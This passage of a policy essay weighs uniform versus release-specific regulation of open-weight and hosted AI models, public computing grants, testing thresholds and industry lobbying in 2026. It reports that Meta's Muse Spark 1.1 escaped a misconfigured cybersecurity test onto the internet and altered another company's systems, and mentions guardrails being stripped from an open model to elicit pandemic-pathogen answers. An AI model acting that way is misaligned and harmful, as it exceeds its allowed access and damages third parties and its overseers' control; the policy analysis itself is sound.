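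It is hard to tell how much research these offers produce. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes, six of them run by AI companies. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda was also awarded 25 seats by one such programme. The university required a review even for free AI tools, and 18 days after the request the only response was an automatic ticket. This is one person's experience at one university, but it shows how a company can count seats as delivered when the team still has no permission to use them.

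Subscriptions also come with the company's restrictions. Anthropic's Fable models still block professional biology queries because of the risk of misuse, so biologists on its programme have to use an older class of model while the company and the US government set up special access to stronger ones. The company can also withdraw a model, as happened in June. A safety researcher with a subscription can question a model but cannot look inside it or retrain it. Paying for subscriptions therefore makes sense for most scientists who use AI, but public computers are more useful to the smaller number who study how it works.

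### Public money for dangerous work

The most serious objection is that a state could pay for a model that helps someone make a weapon. The arithmetic shows that compute thresholds would rarely catch such a model, and the programmes' own criteria might not catch it either.

A public computing programme can impose conditions more easily than a legislature can pass a law, because nobody is entitled to free computing power. It also knows who its users are, what they said they would do and how many hours they have used. Regulators struggle to learn the same things about customers of private clouds. A small panel of specialists could screen every project that trains on biological sequences, and any that requests more than, say, a million chip-hours. The panel could require a test of the finished model before anyone published the weights. Most projects would not need screening, so only a handful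 would be delayed.

The duty to share results would also need an exception. If the biologist found that her model was good at designing toxins, Bristol's terms would still commit her university to making useful results public, unless export-control law forbade it.

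## One rule for all, or separate rules: the arguments tested

A university with a public computing grant, a company that runs a hosted service and a company that publishes its weights could all build equally dangerous models. American law would currently treat them very differently, and people disagree about whether it should.

### The argument for a uniform rule

MacCarthy made the case for uniform regulation in August 2026, soon after the White House exempted open models from its testing framework. In outline, the argument runs:

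1. The danger of a model lies in what it can do.
2. The public is equally exposed to that danger however the developer releases the model.
3. An exemption for one kind of release invites developers to use it.
4. Equal danger should carry equal duties.
5. So every model above a given level of danger should carry the same duties.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet because the outside testing company, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta opened the model to the public on 9 July but did not disclose the breach until 5 August, when it was already planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. He thought it made no sense for Meta to skip the testing a closed model would face just because it planned to release the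 new version's weights.

Meta published an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run the model. Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public. Meta also tested the model against its own safety framework and said the results met the thresholds for release, but published the weights before the full evaluation report.

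This partly supports MacCarthy. Meta did testing despite the exemption, but as far as its announcement shows, nobody outside the company had to agree that the results were good enough for a release it can't undo. The breach is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it happened during a test. A rule that applied only at release might have come too late to prevent it, whether or not the rule was uniform.

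### Where the uniform argument is weak

A model's capabilities limit how much harm it could cause, but they don't determine how much harm is likely. A rule based only on capability would have imposed the same duties for Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model for selected partners. MacCarthy's side can reply that safeguards fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, so officials should plan for the model without them. That is a good reason to give both versions the same tests, but not to require the same monitoring of a vetted bank employee and an anonymous user.

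The claim that the public is equally exposed is harder to defend. MacCarthy anticipates the objection that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though that doesn't prove the method would work. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out.

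He is right that a removable safeguard is worth having, because some people won't bother to remove it. But the comparison leaves out a large difference in degree, because a hosted provider can catch some attempts and a distilled copy is imperfect. If two models are equally capable, the one with published weights exposes the public to more danger, unless people can already download something similar. This undermines the case for identical duties and, even more, the White House exemption, because the added danger is a reason to test open models more strictly.

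Whether developers would exploit an exemption depends on what they would give up. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from hosted access, and publishing a leading model to avoid a voluntary test would let every rival sell it. No developer is known to have published a model for this reason. The temptation is greater for a company that earns little from its model, and it would grow if testing became compulsory and slow. A company can also publish weights without giving up hosted use. Meta's announcement listed seven companies already offering Muse Spark Open over their own APIs, so customers could use it much as they would a closed model.

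A narrower exemption leaves less to exploit. Muse Spark Open's commercial licence terms let many developers, but apparently not all, use the model for free, so it would probably not qualify for the EU's exemption for open models.

One reading of the principle that equal danger should carry equal duties is that every developer must take the same steps. Amodei said in June that if a frontier model failed high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. A developer that publishes a model's weights could never meet a duty to reverse the release.

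The principle could instead mean that every developer must reach the same level of safety by whatever means it chooses. MacCarthy's wording fits this reading, since he wants developers to reduce risks "to acceptable levels". A hosted provider might reach that level by monitoring its customers. A developer that publishes weights would have to do more before release, perhaps by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing deliberately retrained copies of the model. This version of the uniform rule is much easier to defend, but it requires different work for different kinds of release.

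### The argument for separate rules

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing project Drupal, starts from the people who could prevent the harm. He makes the case in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website, dri.es. With a fourth premise about government agencies, which is not his, the argument runs:

1. A duty should fall on whoever is able to carry it out.
2. After release, the provider of a hosted model keeps control of it, while control of an open model passes to many other people.
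3. The same capability adds different amounts of risk depending on how the developer releases it.
4. Supporting research and restricting dangerous models are jobs for different agencies.
5. So capability, release and computing power need separate rules.

Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sites that store weights would check where files came from and whether anyone had tampered with them. Companies that build products would decide what data and tools a model can reach and when a person must approve its actions, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He once wanted a regulator like the FDA for software, but changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many. He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that a car meets safety standards, drivers need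 a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

### Where the separate argument is weak

Buytaert's principle may lead to stricter rules than he wants. A developer that publishes weights has complete control of them until publication and almost none afterwards. If responsibility follows control, most of the developer's duties should come before release. Cars are also a poor comparison on this point, because a manufacturer can recall them and drivers can't copy them.

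Buytaert accepts much of this. He says that releasing a model that made catastrophic harm much easier could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. A government could block such a release, but only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point.

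The important difference between Buytaert and MacCarthy is who bears the burden of proof. Buytaert would let a developer publish a model unless the government can show serious danger. MacCarthy would ban models that fail an assessment, so a developer would have to pass one first. Because current tests can't prove that a model is safe, many models will be shown to be neither safe nor seriously dangerous. Buytaert's rule would allow their release, while a strict version of MacCarthy's would block it. Buytaert's rule seems reasonable for software flaws but much riskier for biology, where Amodei warned in Anthropic's July statement that a defence could take years.

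Control over an open model declines gradually after release. Besides the seven API companies, Meta named four places to download Muse Spark Open, run by Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft. An official who wanted the model taken down on the day of release would have known whom to contact. A week later, contacting them would have achieved less, because anyone with two suitable desktop computers could have been running a private copy. A law could therefore give hosts duties in the first days after a release, when removing a model still does some good.

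Invented numbers can illustrate the claim about added risk. Suppose a model's help raises the success rate of an attack from 3% to 7%, and 10,000 people try to misuse it. If a hosted provider refuses or catches nine in ten of them, 1,000 people get help and about 40 more attacks succeed. If the weights are public and everyone removes the refusals, about 400 more succeed. But if people could already download a model just as good, publishing this one would add almost no risk. An official therefore can't tell from the release form alone whether a model is dangerous. An open model trained on carefully filtered data could add less risk than a hosted model whose provider lets strangers fine-tune it.

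The fourth premise is the weakest. The Commerce Department already has a bureau that restricts chip exports, a centre that tests models and an agency that has advised on open weights. Dividing the work can also leave nobody in charge. In August, 高 reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of AI regulation, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work.

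There is still a case for keeping promotion and enforcement apart. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. An agency that hands out computing time might likewise be slow to find fault with the projects it funded. But two agencies can share one set of test results, so this argument supports separate agencies more than separate rules.

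### Three developers with the same capability

Suppose that three Californian developers each have a model that passes 28 of 40 computer-intrusion tasks (70%), and that the legal cut-off is 50%. Each model is above the cut-off even after allowing for sampling error. A large company trained the first model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it as a hosted service. A small company made the second by distillation, used 3.5 × 10^24 operations and plans to publish the weights. A university trained the third with 2 × 10^24 operations on a public machine, and only 12 researchers can use it.

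A uniform rule might require all three to test before release, report incidents, monitor use, keep the ability to shut the model down and pay for a yearly audit. The large company can do all of this. If it earns $2 billion a year, a $300,000 audit would cost it 0.015% of that.

The small company can pay for the audit and run the tests, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies or shut them down. It must keep the weights private or break the law, so the rule in effect bans open release, though nobody decided to ban it. That might be the right result for this model, but the release would be illegal because the company can't monitor its users, and officials would never have had to ask whether the release adds any danger.

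The university is the most likely to be over-regulated. Monitoring 12 known researchers is easy, and the machine's operator can halt their work. The largest grant in the recent British call supplies about that much computing, worth $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the audit would cost more than a tenth of that amount every year, even though no outsider can use the model.

Legislators could fix these problems by dropping every duty that one of the three can't reasonably meet. That would leave only testing and incident reports, and the large company would no longer have to monitor millions of users, although it could do so easily.

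The separate rules in force in December 2026 have nearly the opposite effect. California's SB 53 covers the large company, which might also take part in the voluntary federal review. It doesn't cover the small company or the university, because both used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The university has to follow the terms of its grant, which might not require a test for hacking ability. The federal framework also exempts the small company's model because its weights will be public, so no rule applies to the small company, although its release is the only one of the three that nobody can reverse.

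A uniform rule might also miss the small company. If the rule began at 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, it would miss both smaller models. In this example, the choice of trigger matters more than the choice between one rule and several.

A member of the university team could also upload the weights, which would put the team in the small company's position. Separate rules need a duty that applies when a developer moves from one category to another, and officials need a way to learn of the move before it happens.

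### How the rules affect one another

Exempting open models weakens the accompanying capability rule, partly because it removes a source of information. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says that open models might face American review later if their abilities jumped. That would require someone to notice the jump. Government testers do examine important open models after release, when the results can warn defenders but can't stop the weights from spreading.

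The voluntary September accord fills a little of this gap. It applies to companies however they release their models, and two of the six that joined, Meta and Nvidia, publish weights. But it leaves out smaller open developers, such as the American start-up Reflection AI, which MacCarthy mentions.

Chip controls can push foreign developers towards open release, because serving a model to many customers can take far more chips than training it. A model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time needs about 8.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Producing 10 trillion tokens a day would take 8.4 × 10^23 operations, or about 24,000 chips at the useful speed assumed earlier, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. A laboratory with enough chips to train a good model but not to serve it worldwide can publish the weights and let companies in other countries run the model on their own chips.

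It is hard to tell how strong this effect is. Chinese developers also publish weights to win users, and Meta publishes them without facing any shortage of American chips. Amodei expects the controls to help on balance, because a country with fewer chips will build weaker models of every kind. The controls could both weaken Chinese models and make Chinese laboratories keener to publish them. A government that planned its chip rules and release rules separately could easily miss the second effect.

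Public computing programmes can make capability rules work better by letting outsiders check developers' claims. A university would need at least nine chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each to hold Muse Spark Open, and perhaps 12 to run it comfortably. A small British grant of 10,000 chip-hours would run 12 chips for about 35 days, long enough for a team to remove the model's refusals, repeat some of Meta's tests and publish the results.

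Restrictions on open weights would make such checks harder. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A blanket ban could leave researchers who use public machines with fewer models to study, and officials with less evidence about the models they had banned. An exception for approved laboratories would help, as long as foreign developers kept publishing their models.

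Measures against distillation can also affect open release. Axios reports that advocates of open models fear restrictions would cover independently developed models too. If the government punished any developer whose model resembled an American one, a small company would have to prove where its model's abilities came from. A large company with complete training records could prove this more easily.

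### A common test with different duties afterwards

A compromise would give every sufficiently capable model the same test and then set its duties according to how the developer releases it. The tiered proposal by Özcan and colleagues is a version of this, and Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would supply the first half. Applied to the three developers above, the rules might look like this:

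| Test result | Hosted service | Published weights | University model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the line | Ordinary law | Publish freely | Ordinary law |
| Too close to call | Monitor use and test again | Wait for more tests | Protect the weights |
| Clearly above the line | Vetted users first | Wait until defences improve or a comparable model is available | Named researchers only |

This design keeps what seems soundest in both arguments. Officials would learn what every capable model can do, and nobody would be required to do the impossible. It would also have caught the small company's model if the threshold for testing had been low enough.

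However, the same test error would have very different consequences for hosted and open models. If a harmless model scores too high, a hosted provider monitors some customers unnecessarily, while a developer that meant to publish the weights loses months. If a dangerous model scores too low, only the hosted provider can correct the mistake later. Officials would want a wider safety margin for published weights, so the common test would have two pass marks. The stricter mark follows directly from open developers being unable to withdraw a model, though they would see it as discrimination.

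Keeping the test secret would strengthen that complaint. The large companies that previewed the White House framework gained what Stan calls an incumbent advantage, because they can prepare while smaller rivals have to guess. Officials could at least give every developer the same description of the test on the same day.

Someone also has to decide which models to test. If the trigger is training compute, distilled models will fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that American states could count compute differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's did not, even if both set the same threshold. Testing every model would avoid this problem but overwhelm the testers. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Sending all ten to the same government laboratory would waste most of the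 laboratory's time.

The hardest problem is a foreign developer that ignores the test. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too. MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on passing the test. That threat would matter to a Chinese company that sells a hosted service in the United States, but less to one that gives its weights away and earns little from American users. MacCarthy is probably right that the current exemption wastes some bargaining power, though it is hard to say how much.

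### Who wants what

The table compares what the main groups wanted in the second half of 2026 with what each could gain. The accounts of what they wanted come largely from 高 and Axios.

| Group | What it wants | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One national framework that replaces state rules | Lower legal costs; protection for its hosted business |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests for open and closed models; chip controls; action on distillation | Stricter scrutiny of open rivals, though its own models would face the tests too |
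| Google | An industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits | Influence over the standards |
| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Few early limits on open models | Users for Meta's models; more sales of cloud services and chips |
| Safety advocates | Strong tests and power to block a release | Little direct profit, but more influence |
| Academic researchers | Continued access to weights | Models they can study and alter |
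| Trump administration | Voluntary tests of closed models; more American open models | A lead over China without a formal licensing system |

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the industry letter supporting open weights also defended distillation as an ordinary technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. That position would suit companies that distil other developers' models, though the technique is common.

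Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle that question. Some critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic would benefit from strict rules on open models. But in the summer it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of developers' models every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. Axios reports that OpenAI backed a version without those provisions.

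Anthropic's draft federal bill fits that record less well. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked text read like business interests winning out over safety concerns, and that it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Stating a principle commits a company to little, so the bills it drafts or endorses are better evidence of what it wants.

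This helps explain why OpenAI supports both sides. It signed the letter for open weights, has published an open model and speaks of democratising access, but it wants all this to happen within a national framework whose details it hadn't explained by July. 高 reports that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, hoped large states would pass similar laws and Congress would then adopt the result nationally. Such a law would be uniform across the states, but it could still set different rules for open and closed models.

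Safety advocates disagree about openness, but many want stronger powers than the companies do. Some company employees also want to go further. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That request concerns development inside laboratories, so it would also apply to models that are never released.

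Governments also have competing interests. In September Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the government to support American open models, but emphasises making them safer. A bill could serve both aims if it paid for research on safeguards that survive retraining. A bill that only encouraged people to use American models would change who supplied the weights without making them harder to misuse.

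The administration has also spoken of uniform rules. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.
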